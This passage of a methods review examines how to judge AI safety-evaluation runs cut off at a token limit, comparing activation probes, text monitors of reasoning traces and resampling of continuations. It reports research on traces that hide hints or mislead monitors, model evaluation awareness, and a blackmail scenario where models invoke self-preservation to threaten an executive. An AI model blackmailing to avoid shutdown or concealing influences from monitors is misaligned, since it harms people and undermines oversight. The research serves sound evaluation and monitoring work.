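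The complete traces in these experiments were also produced under a thinking budget. As the budget doubled from 500 tokens to 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, s1.1-7B's average trace grew from 33 sentences to 64, 126 and 239. This suggests that most traces used their full budget. If so, the final response was usually a forced answer at the limit, like the responses the model wrote after each removal. The results show that a probe can predict what a model will do when it has to stop at a chosen point, but not how well it would predict the natural continuation.

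### Why the text misleads

Harm classifiers fail partly because a model can write harmful reasoning and then refuse. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in the DeepSeek-R1 family (1.5 to 671 billion parameters), using the safety classifier Llama-Guard to judge each trace and its answer separately. The prompts came from StrongReject, which contains direct harmful requests, and WildJailbreak, which contains requests written to get around safety training.

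| Trace | Answer | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

On StrongReject, 57.2% of traces were unsafe, and 39% of these (22.4 / 57.2) ended in a safe answer. On WildJailbreak, 44.6% were unsafe, and 18% of these (8.1 / 44.6) ended in a safe answer. Safe traces predicted the answer better, with only 4% ending in an unsafe answer on StrongReject and 12% on WildJailbreak.

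An evaluator who scored each run by its trace would report a harm rate of 57% on StrongReject, when the true rate was 36.5%. On WildJailbreak, the same method would give 44.6%, close to the true 43.0%, because false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. It would still mislabel about one run in seven. An accurate overall rate on one benchmark therefore doesn't show that a text monitor can judge individual runs.

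Some of the mismatches may be mistakes by Llama-Guard, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time in a pilot test. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) reports a lower rate of mismatch between trace and output, 3–12% depending on the model and dataset, compared with 24% and 15% in Jiang and colleagues' results. How misleading the text is depends on the models, prompts and judges used.

A trace can also mislead by leaving out a hint that changed the answer. Jia and colleagues tested two models and found a difference of 35 percentage points in how often their traces acknowledged such a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) found a spread of 50 points across a wider range of open-weight reasoning models, and the rate also varied with the type of hint. A text monitor that works well on one model may therefore fail on another.

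A trace that doesn't mention a hint can still be useful for prediction. A monitor normally sees the prompt as well, so it can read the hint and allow for it. Prediction is harder when neither the prompt nor the trace reveals an influence, such as a tendency the model acquired in training. *Lie to Me* cites work by Zaman and Srivastava showing that a trace can be faithful without explicitly mentioning the hint, so counting how often traces mention hints may understate how much they reveal.

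### Answers that the text has not revealed

The text can also lag behind the model's activations. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final choice on multiple-choice questions, using DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers trained probes on the model's activations, forced the model to answer partway through its reasoning, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash read each partial trace and report which answer, if any, the model had settled on. The easier questions, from MMLU-Redux, mostly tested recall, while the harder ones, from GPQA-Diamond, required graduate-level science.

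On the easier questions, probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the text monitor reached similar accuracy later. On one question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90% before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On the harder questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

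Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. If the two rise together, the difference in their rates is near 0. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, it varied less, from 0.435 on the easier questions to 0.227 on the harder ones.

The comparison makes the text look less useful to an evaluator than it is. Boppana and colleagues wanted to know what the partial trace showed, so they told the monitor to answer "N/A" if the trace didn't indicate a choice. A monitor asked for its best guess could have answered many of the easy questions and assumed that DeepSeek-R1 would reach the same answer. The gap shows that the choice was predictable before the trace indicated it, but it doesn't show that someone with the question and the trace couldn't have predicted it.

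The kind of probe mattered a lot. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, reports in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that linear probes on a single token never exceeded 31.85% accuracy on the easier questions, where guessing gives 25%. Attention probes, which combine earlier tokens using learned weights, averaged 87.98%. Chan and colleagues succeeded with a linear probe on one token, possibly because refusal looks similar from one request to the next, whereas the meaning of "option B" changes with every question. An evaluator can't conclude from one failed probe that the activations contain no information about the outcome.

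The text partly reflected the model's actual reasoning, even on easy questions. Boppana and colleagues looked for steps where DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or suddenly realised something. These made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the others. So a passage beginning with "wait" is some evidence that the model is uncertain. But such passages didn't consistently occur when the probe's prediction changed, so they are a poor guide to when the outcome changed.

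In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared text and activations at every step across nine models and seven reasoning benchmarks. They used the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations directly into next-token probabilities, to estimate how strongly the model favoured the correct answer. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, then checked whether that answer had appeared in the text so far.

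The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, with a range from 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of planning puzzles to 92% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a broad knowledge test. In 58.0% of the mismatches that Li and colleagues detected, the internal signal was barely changing while the model kept writing. Two tests suggest that the model didn't need many of these steps. Replacing the text of these steps with unrelated text changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, and cutting the trace at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step.

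The 61.9% figure is hard to interpret as a measure of faithfulness. The internal measure tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect commitment to a wrong one. The text measure counts the answer as reached once it appears, even if the model is only listing it as a possibility. Both measures also need an answer key, and there isn't one for a choice between helping and refusing.

### A benchmark of hard predictions

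Most of these comparisons gave probes an advantage, because probes learned from many labelled examples and most text monitors learned from few or none. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues included a control for this in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, a set of nine tasks released in 2026. Alongside probes and monitors based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, they trained a simple classifier on word frequencies in the text. It learned from the same examples as the probes but had no access to activations.

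For most tasks, they scored each method by multiplying the share of positive cases it caught by the share of negative cases it cleared. Guessing at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and always predicting "yes" scores 0. They tested each method on data similar to its training or tuning examples and on data of a different kind.

In one task, the methods had to predict whether Gemma 3 27B, a Google chat model, would delete itself. The prompt gave Gemma a puzzle and a command it could use to "safely delete" itself if it became frustrated. The user then rejected every answer. After many rejections, Gemma often wrote that it was broken and issued the command. Ivanova and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from each conversation. They labelled the conversation positive if Gemma used the command in its next response in at least 80% of them, and negative if it used the command within two turns in at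 most 20%. They balanced the test set by puzzle, number of turns and response length so that a method couldn't succeed just by detecting long conversations.

Two of the three kinds of probe scored best, well ahead of every text method. But the GPT-5.2 monitors that gave a score from 0 to 100 had a similar AUROC to the probes, meaning they ranked the conversations about as well. These monitors scored lower because their cutoffs were wrong, much like the text methods on some of Chan and colleagues' models. An evaluator could correct the cutoffs with even a modest set of labelled cases.

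Another task, directly relevant to truncated runs, was to predict from part of a Qwen3-32B trace whether the model would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Every kind of probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on mathematics, even when trained on other subjects. The GPT-5.2 monitors did worse than chance when tuned on other subjects, because they nearly always predicted that the reasoning would end soon. This error is understandable, since Qwen often states its answer and then checks it again. In one example, it checked the same answer 13 times. Such a probe could help an evaluator tell a run that was about to finish from one that was stuck in a loop.

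Text monitors did comparatively well at detecting whether a model had followed a hint or reached the answer independently. The hint was a line in the prompt attributing the correct answer to a Stanford professor. On familiar data, GPT-5.2 monitors scored 0.77 and probes scored 0.60–0.66. On new data, the attention probe did better, scoring 0.67 against 0.46 for the GPT-5.2 monitor given no examples. In an earlier version where the hint could be wrong, monitors reached an AUROC above 0.96, often simply by checking whether the answer was correct.

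Every trained method beat every GPT-5.2 monitor on new data, averaged over the seven main tasks, and the word-frequency classifier was among the better ones. Some of the probes' advantage in this benchmark must therefore come from training on labelled examples, not from access to activations. The text held predictive information that GPT-5.2 missed when it read the trace.

The benchmark can't show how often reading a trace fails, because Ivanova and colleagues deliberately favoured tasks that were difficult for GPT-5.2. They write that monitors already perform well on most realistic tasks. In the self-deletion and stopping tasks, they also discarded prefixes whose continuations were too mixed, so the scores leave out the cases where the outcome was least settled.

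### Why early predictions differ between studies

Chan and colleagues found that the first few sentences of a trace were weakly predictive, but Ri and colleagues could predict refusal well from the first reasoning token. No one has run both tests on the same models and prompts, though the published figures account for part of the difference.

The two groups used different metrics, and F1 depends heavily on how common safe responses are. Suppose a probe is right equally often on safe and unsafe responses, with accuracy b, and that a share s of responses are safe. Then

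F1 = 2sb / (2sb + 1 − b).

In Chan and colleagues' 500-token data for s1.1-7B on StrongReject, 27% of cases were positive (s = 0.27). At that rate, Ri and colleagues' balanced accuracies of 76–88% would equal an F1 of 63–80, and Chan and colleagues' F1 of 50 with none of the trace would equal a balanced accuracy of about 65%. The two results still differ, but by less than the figures "50" and "0.95" suggest. By the same formula, a coin flip has an F1 of 35, so the scores of 35–40 for distant responses after five sentences or fewer are barely better than chance.

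Another difference is that Chan and colleagues used only harmful requests, while Ri and colleagues included harmless ones, so a probe could score higher by telling the two apart. This doesn't seem to explain much of the gap, because Ri and colleagues' AUROC was 0.90–0.97 on all prompts together, and the range they emphasise, 0.84–0.95, appears to cover harmful and harmless prompts separately.

The amount of independent training data is a more likely explanation. Chan and colleagues' StrongReject examples all came from 313 requests, and hundreds of prefixes of the same trace don't make up for having few different requests. This limitation matters most at the start of a trace, when the probe's input contains little besides the request. Ri and colleagues had 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless prompts and trained their probe specifically for the first token.

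The models may also settle on an outcome at different points in the trace. Chan and colleagues' probe improved steadily throughout the traces of the s1.1 models, which had learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, none of them about safety. Its performance levelled off for the models DeepSeek had trained, which suggests that the useful information appeared earlier in their traces.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, provide more evidence on one of those DeepSeek models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They chose 32 prompts on which different traces led to different outcomes, and sampled ten continuations after each sentence. The outcome often stabilized after the first sentence. For a request about identity theft, they fixed the opening sentence and scored compliance from 0 to 1. The average score over 15 continuations was 0.00 when the trace began by noting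 that someone was asking how to commit the crime, and 0.98 when it began with the model trying to work out how someone might commit it. In GPT-OSS-20B, outcomes stabilized more gradually.

For prompts like these, a probe applied before the first sentence can't identify the outcome. The deciding information appears in the first sentence, but as a difference in wording that a human reader would probably ignore. A classifier trained on the same model's traces might learn to use that difference.

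### What a probe needs, and when text is enough

To train a probe, an evaluator needs access to the model's weights and a set of runs with known outcomes. Outside evaluators often can't access the weights of commercial models. The set of runs can be small, since Chan and colleagues' probe worked with as few as 50 examples, but both outcomes were common in their data. If 1% of runs end in sabotage, an evaluator needs about 5,000 runs to collect 50 examples of it. The examples must also resemble the unfinished runs. A probe trained on short, finished traces may do badly on an unusually long run that reached its limit.

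Probes can fail when the task changes. Chan and colleagues tested their probe on new requests, but these came from the same benchmark it was trained on. One of Ivanova and colleagues' tasks was to estimate how undecided a model was partway through its reasoning. The attention probe explained 42% of the variation on familiar questions, but on other datasets it typically did worse than always predicting the average. The GPT-5.2 monitors also failed on those datasets, so switching to text would not have solved the problem. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that the methods detected something real but converted it to the wrong scale.

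Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their probe shows a correlation and may not have found the cause of the model's behaviour. A stable correlation is enough for prediction, but it doesn't show that the model had decided, and the probe may fail where the correlation no longer holds. Interventions offer stronger evidence of causation. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusal from the activations of four reasoning models, and all four complied with more harmful requests. But removing it also typically cut scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%, so the direction was not specific to refusal.

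Text may also plausibly become more informative when a model needs its reasoning to reach an answer. Boppana and colleagues' results on hard questions support this, as do their tests of smaller models, which had to work out answers that larger ones could recall. But Li and colleagues found that, across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, text and activations agreed less where reasoning improved accuracy more (r = −0.42). One set of planning puzzles strongly influenced that correlation, which was not significant when they compared ranks instead of values. The evidence is too mixed for an evaluator to assume that a trace is reliable because the task is difficult. Neither study tested refusals, and a model may not need any reasoning to refuse many requests.

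Training can also change how much the text reveals. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) used Chan and colleagues' prefix method to test a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model before and after training intended to make its reasoning easier to monitor. The training improved predictions by two text monitors and a probe on all three refusal benchmarks. A comparison between text and activations therefore applies to a particular version of a model. An evaluator should repeat the comparison on finished runs from the version under test before using either method to score unfinished ones.

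## The view that an unfinished trace must be continued many times

Forced answers and probes are indirect ways to estimate the continuation probability q. An evaluator who can run the model can estimate q directly by sampling many natural continuations. On this view, the share of continuations that end in harm is the best available estimate of what the model would have done, and other methods are useful only for approximating that share with less compute.

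Sampling continuations needs no labelled examples, unlike training a probe. It also doesn't depend on the trace being faithful, since nobody has to infer from its words what the model would have done.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, point out another advantage. Let h_t be the prefix after t steps and q_t its continuation probability. Then

E[q_{t+1} | h_t] = q_t.

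The next sentence may raise or lower q, but the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero. In the email trace, q moves from 0.56 to either 0.90 or 0.05, and the weighted average of those two values is still 0.56. So q at the cut already accounts for every later reversal, including one where the model leans toward refusal for most of the trace and then complies.

An answer forced partway through a model's reasoning can differ in a predictable direction from the one it reaches if it continues. Zhou and colleagues took 90 points where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had already solved a mathematics problem and inserted a sentence that falsely announced an error and gave a wrong answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards were correct in only 32.2% of cases. When the model went on reasoning, it finished with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, almost as often as without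 the insertion (94.4%).

### The procedure and its error

To estimate q for one truncated run, an evaluator would:

1. Restore everything the model had before it at the cut, including the system prompt, the user's messages, the tool descriptions and the reasoning so far, with the reasoning still open. The model version and sampling settings should also match.
2. Sample N continuations, each with new random draws and a larger token budget than the original run had.
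3. Judge each outcome with the scorer that judged the finished runs.
4. Divide the number of harmful outcomes by N to get an estimate, q̂, and compute its standard error.

Saved text may not be enough for the first step, because a tokenizer can split the same text in more than one way, especially if the cut falls inside a word. Saving the original tokens is safer.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make results less noisy, because this can change the quantity being measured. Suppose the probability of a correct one-token answer varies evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. The average score at the normal temperature is 2/3. At zero temperature, the model always answers correctly when that probability is above 1/2 and incorrectly when it is below, so the average becomes 3/4.

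The larger budget in the second step can let many more runs finish. When Zhou and colleagues raised the limit for their 1.5-billion-parameter model from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the share of runs that hit it fell from 44% to 11%. Raising the limit doesn't affect how the model reasons if the prompt doesn't mention the limit.

Scorer errors matter most when harm is rare. If q is 2%, a scorer that catches 90% of harmful outcomes and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones will report a rate of 4.7%. Sampling more continuations would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

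For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the standard error is

SE = √(q̂(1 − q̂) / N).

With q̂ = 0.3 and N = 100, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 39%. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations. If no continuation ends in harm, the formula wrongly gives an error of zero. The evaluator can then report the largest q that would produce no harmful outcomes at least 5% of the time, which is about 3/N when N is large.

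| Continuations | Standard error if q̂ = 0.3 | Upper limit on q if none are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 points | 26% |
| 30 | 8.4 points | 9.5% |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 3.0% |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 0.3% |

### More prefixes or more continuations

An evaluator who wants to judge one run should spend every continuation on its prefix. To estimate an average over many runs, it is usually better to spread them out. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from differences between questions and a part that comes from chance in the answers. With M prefixes in place of questions and N continuations from each, the variance is

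Var(q)/M + E[q(1 − q)]/(MN).

Extra continuations per prefix shrink only the second term. Suppose every value of q is equally common, as in Miller's worked example, and the evaluator can run 1,000 continuations in total. Running one continuation from each of 1,000 prefixes gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Running ten from each of 100 prefixes gives 3.2 points, and running 100 from each of ten prefixes gives 9.2.

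*How Low Can You Go* (2026) expresses the same tradeoff as a smaller effective sample size. If ρ is the correlation between two completions of the same prompt, k completions are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the example above, ρ is 1/3, so ten continuations of one prefix are worth 2.5 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than three. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) gives a more extreme case, using mathematics problems generated from templates. With ρ at 0.74, going from five to ten problems per template lowers the error by only about 2%.

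This arithmetic assumes that the evaluator can always find more prefixes. But if 30 runs in an evaluation hit the limit, there are only 30 prefixes, and the evaluator may want to know only about those runs. The first term then drops out. Twenty continuations from each prefix would estimate their average q with a standard error of at most 2.0 points, and the evaluator could use that estimate to correct the reported rate of harm.

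### What resampling found in blackmail traces

Macar and colleagues used this method to study why models resort to blackmail. In their scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a consulting firm's email. Alex learns from the emails that the new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. The researchers tested two Qwen models, Nvidia's version of a Llama model and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations at every sentence. A language model sorted the responses into six categories, ranging from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

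To measure how much a sentence mattered, they compared what happened after it with what happened when the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p′(a) log[p′(a) / p(a)],

where p(a) is the share of continuations with outcome a when the sentence stays, and p′(a) is the share when a different sentence replaces it. D is zero if the two distributions are the same.

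By this measure, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. But a model often brings a removed idea back later in the trace, which hides the effect of removing it. Macar and colleagues therefore measured *resilience*, the number of times they had to resample before an idea stayed out. After each attempt, they found the new sentence closest in meaning to the original and, if it was similar enough, cut the trace there and resampled. They then repeated the comparison using only continuations in which the idea never returned.

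Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience, at about one to four rounds. Removing them for good changed the outcomes by a divergence of only 0.001–0.003. If the only outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail, each starting at 50%, that would be a shift of about two to four percentage points. Sentences that made a plan, such as emailing Johnson with a threat to expose the affair, had a larger effect. The critical ones were harder to remove, and removing them for good changed the outcomes substantially.

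Suppose a trace breaks off just after the model writes that it must survive at all costs. These results suggest that the sentence should barely change a reader's estimate of the chance of blackmail, because blackmail would have been about as likely if the model had written something else there. The earlier text may still justify a high estimate.

Macar and colleagues found a clear example of this in another test, in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanied a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. In the blackmail scenario, a plan to send a threat is more informative than talk of survival. A trace that stops just before such a plan may be nearly as worrying as one that includes it, because the model is likely to come back to the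 idea.

All 80 traces came from one scenario and ended in blackmail, so the experiment doesn't show how often talk of survival leads to blackmail in general. Macar and colleagues present the self-preservation result as a lack of evidence for the motive, not as proof that the models don't have it.

### Text the model would write itself

Continuing a prefix is different from editing it first. Macar and colleagues call an edit *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and *off-policy* if not. Most sentences that researchers write by hand are off-policy.

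The researchers compared off-policy and on-policy sentences by inserting second thoughts, such as doubts and ethical concerns, into traces from the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, or came from other models or from the same model in a different context. They got the on-policy sentences by sampling possible next sentences from the model and keeping those with the intended meaning.

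Off-policy insertions mostly had near-zero effects on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. On-policy insertions had larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail traces, the model carried on as before after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the on-policy ones, but it changed its immediate plan about equally often (65% and 67%). Much of the difference in outcomes probably depended on whether the new plan lasted.

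Handwritten text can have a strong effect. On mathematics problems, models carried on as before after only 9.2% of handwritten sentences, compared with 32.3% of on-policy ones. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, also found sizeable effects in a safety test. They took Qwen3-32B's traces on 52 harmful requests, replaced one sentence in each with a remark that the user was testing the model, and sampled 50 continuations. Compliance rates differed by 21.9 percentage points depending on whether the remark was about following complex instructions or about the ability to refuse.

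An evaluator should therefore add nothing to an unfinished trace. Telling the model to wrap up, like adding the phrase that forces an answer, is an off-policy edit whose effect is hard to predict.

Zhuang and Aranguri also cut traces just before a sentence in which Qwen3-32B suggested that the user was testing it. The model still made the same kind of suggestion in 66% of the continuations. They contrast this with earlier work on Kimi K2.5, in which the sentence itself drove the change in compliance. A cut just before such a sentence therefore loses little information in some models, but in others it may leave out the step that changes what the model does.

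### Influences that the trace never mentions

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study hints that a trace doesn't mention. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more common. For each question, they found a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

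They then cut each trace after every sentence, pasted the prefix into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The longer the prefix, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. One sign of the bias was that the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

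A reader looking for one false or suspicious sentence could easily miss an influence like this. An evaluator can still measure its effect on the outcome by sampling continuations, if the original prompt is restored along with the reasoning. If the prompt is incomplete, the continuations will reflect only the influence already present in the text.

### Where the outcome changes

Sampling from several points in a trace shows how the outcome developed. In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) split mathematics traces at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and generated one continuation from each break. They tested seven open-weight models on two years of the AIME competition. Taking the most common answer instead of the original one raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points (four of 30 problems) on the first year's problems and up to 10 points (three of 30) on the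 second's. Accuracy fell slightly in a few cases. Answers varied more on problems that the model had originally got wrong.

A single run can therefore end in an answer that its reasoning would not usually have led to. But the pooled answers come from different prefixes, so their proportions don't estimate q at any one of them. The experiment also limited each continuation to 8,192 new tokens. If a response had no clearly marked answer, another model picked the most likely number, so some unfinished continuations may have been counted as finished.

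Sometimes most of the change in q happens within a few words. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, call such a stretch a critical window. Their theory compares the prefixes of runs that end differently, for example the first t tokens of many runs that end in compliance with the first t tokens of many that end in refusal. Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap.

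Early on, the prefixes of compliant runs may be within a small distance ε of the prefixes of all runs. Continuing a compliant run from such an early point gives roughly the overall mix of compliance and refusal. Later, the distance between compliant and refusing prefixes may reach 1 − ε² or more, at which point continuations of a compliant run nearly always comply. The critical window lies between these two points, and it is short if both kinds of run look alike until a few words separate them.

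Li, Karan and Chen looked for critical windows by cutting responses at successive fractions of their length and sampling 100 continuations at each cut. They counted a window wherever the probability of reaching the original answer jumped by more than 0.5 between neighbouring cuts. On competition mathematics, they found windows in 42.2% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B, 30.2% from a Phi-3 model and 16.6% from a Qwen-2.5 model. None of these is a reasoning model, so the rates may differ for long traces.

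In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for single tokens at which the success rate drops suddenly. They took mathematics solutions from seven models and sampled 64 continuations after each token. They flagged a token if the success rate fell by more than 0.1 + 1.645 × SE, where SE is the standard error of the difference. For example, Llama-3.1-8B wrote an extra 7 where it needed a 3 while factoring 1,092, and most continuations from that point failed.

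With so many tokens to test, some drops will pass this threshold by chance. If the true success rate stayed at 0.5, the test would still flag roughly one token in several hundred. Ko and colleagues guarded against this by sampling new continuations around the first flagged token of each incorrect solution. For Llama-3.1-8B on school-level problems, 60% of the new continuations succeeded from just before the token and 23% from just after it. *Expanding LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly chooses restart points with one set of continuations and scores them with another. Any turning point found by searching a trace should be checked with continuations that weren't used to find it.

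A solution can recover after a sharp drop in its success rate. Of the 358 solutions with at least one flagged token, 32.4% still reached the right answer. In one, the success rate fell to 0.16, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct itself.

An estimate of q therefore applies only to the exact prefix that the evaluator continued. Cutting the trace a few words earlier or later could give a very different value. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) suggests a way to find sensitive places with little compute. Resampling produced about 1.36 times as many distinct answers where the model's uncertainty about the next token rose sharply as where it barely changed. An evaluator could check for such a rise at the cut before deciding how many continuations to run.

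### Cost, access and continuations that fail

Macar and colleagues name the computing required as the main limitation of resampling, and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors for 1,610 pairs of model and problem, or about two and a half hours per pair. Most of that time went to sampling after nearly every token, whereas an evaluator with a truncated run needs to sample from only one point. Continuing 50 truncated runs 100 times each, at an average of 5,000 tokens per continuation, would take 25 million tokens. Starting with ten continuations and adding more only where the outcomes differ would use fewer tokens, but ten harmless outcomes in a row are still compatible with a q as high as 26%.

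Access can be a harder problem, because the evaluator needs the raw trace and a way to make the model continue it. Open weights provide both, but with a commercial model they depend on what the provider allows. A summary of the reasoning can't replace the raw trace. *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear awareness of being in an evaluation in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's raw traces, but in only 2.6% of the summaries. Continuing from a summary would also be off-policy, since the model didn't write that text as its reasoning. Without the raw trace, an outside evaluator can rerun the original prompt many times, but that gives the average for the prompt and ignores the information in the unfinished trace. The alternative is to ask the developer to run the continuations.

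Some continuations will also hit the larger limit. Suppose 30 out of 100 end in compliance, 59 end in refusal and 11 never finish. The share that would comply could be from 30% to 41%, before allowing for sampling error. Leaving out the unfinished ones gives 34%, but this assumes they would have complied at the same rate as the finished ones.

Finally, the restored run may differ from the original because the provider has updated the model or the software formats the saved conversation differently. The evaluator must also restore any files and tools an agent was using. Small numerical differences are less worrying because they should have little effect on the share of continuations that end in harm.

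Evaluators can check the restoration by cutting finished runs at points chosen without regard to the outcome, continuing each one, and comparing the new rate of harm with the original rate. Because q has no predictable drift, the two rates should differ only by sampling error.

Zhou and colleagues' results allow such a check. The researchers sampled four continuations from each of 379 points where their 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the right answer. On average, 3.6% of the continuations ended with a wrong answer, close to the 3.2% of original runs (12 of 379) that did. Continuations from the 12 points where the original run had gone wrong were much less likely to keep the right answer than those from the other points (47.9% compared with 98.0%).

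## The view that unfinished runs should be treated as missing outcomes

When an evaluator can't sample continuations, or some continuations hit their own limit, the evaluator can record each run as harmful, harmless or unfinished, and treat the outcomes of unfinished runs as missing.

### How the rule for truncated runs changes the result

Suppose that an evaluator runs a model 1,000 times with a budget of 8,000 tokens per run. Of these runs, 700 finish, 35 of them harmfully, and the other 300 hit the limit. The harm rate depends on what the evaluator does with the 300:

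| Treatment of truncated runs | Calculation | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 35 / 700 | 5.0% |
| Count them as harmless | 35 / 1,000 | 3.5% |
| Count them as harmful | 335 / 1,000 | 33.5% |
| Use an average continuation probability of 0.20 | (35 + 0.20 × 300) / 1,000 | 9.5% |

A second model finishes all 1,000 runs, 60 of which end in harm, so its harm rate is 6.0% however the evaluator counts truncated runs. The first model looks safer if the evaluator leaves out its truncated runs or counts them as harmless. If 20% of those runs would have ended in harm, the first model is more dangerous.

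Leaving truncated runs out gives the completed-only rate, which assumes that they would have been harmful as often as the finished ones. If they wouldn't have been, the error is

overall rate − completed-only rate = r(q̄ − c),

where r is the share of runs that hit the limit, q̄ is their average continuation probability and c is the completed-only rate. In the example, the difference is 0.30 × (0.20 − 0.05), or 4.5 percentage points.

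*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a similar product to decide which results need checking. It multiplies the truncation rate by the gap in pass rates between truncated and other responses. But the pass rate for truncated responses comes from a judge reading unfinished text, so the product can't show how much the missing endings would have changed the result.

Researchers differ in how they score truncated responses. *LatentMD* (2026), a test of formatting errors, drops them. This removed about 12–13% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses and none of GPT-4o's or Claude Sonnet 4's, so the models' scores cover different sets of prompts. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) counts truncated responses as wrong. When GPT-5 added binary numbers with reasoning switched on, between 3% and 25% of its responses were truncated, depending on the input format. Excluding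 them would have raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some problem sizes.

Inspect scores runs that hit a limit but, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, doesn't score runs that fail with an error. If 100 of the 300 unfinished runs had crashed and the scorer counted the other 200 as harmless, the evaluator would report 35 / 900, or 3.9%.

Readers often can't undo these choices, because the published results don't give the counts. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, examined 102 safety evaluations of multi-step agents and found no separation in 79 of them between runs that exhausted their budget and runs that failed. That number is approximate, because it includes evaluations that don't mention the distinction, and because a second person who checked a sample of 30 agreed with Bouke on questions like this only about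 three-quarters of the time.

### Three states as competing risks

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) gives the three-state record a mathematical form taken from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long an event takes to happen when some observations end before it happens. Two events are *competing risks* if each rules out the other. A patient who dies of a stroke can't later die of cancer, and a response that finishes correctly can't also finish incorrectly.

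Let T be the number of tokens a response would need to finish, and C the token budget. Each response gets one of three codes:

- **1** if it finishes within the budget (T ≤ C) and is correct
- **2** if it finishes within the budget and is incorrect
- **0** if it is still unfinished at the limit (T > C)

One question can produce all three. When asked for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, Qwen3-8B gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens in one response and a wrong answer, 353, after 3,032 tokens in another. In a third, it was still testing 43 when it reached the 4,096-token limit, so the researchers know only that T is greater than 4,096.

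In a safety evaluation, code 1 becomes harmless and code 2 becomes harmful. Three probabilities then describe the model at any budget B:

- F₁(B), the probability that a run finishes harmlessly within B tokens
- F₂(B), the probability that it finishes harmfully within B tokens
- S(B), the probability that it is still unfinished

F₁, F₂ and S always add up to 1. In the example, they are 0.665, 0.035 and 0.30. Jiang and colleagues write accuracy among completed responses as F₁ / (1 − S). The equivalent for harm is the completed-only rate, F₂ / (1 − S), which is 0.035 / 0.70, or 5.0%.

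The completed-only rate is hard to interpret because its denominator, 1 − S, grows with the budget. A larger budget adds slower runs to the group, and these may end differently from the faster ones. Suppose the evaluator had also recorded the state of each run at 4,000 tokens and had later let every run continue to 32,000:

| Budget | Harmless (F₁) | Harmful (F₂) | Unfinished (S) | Completed-only rate |
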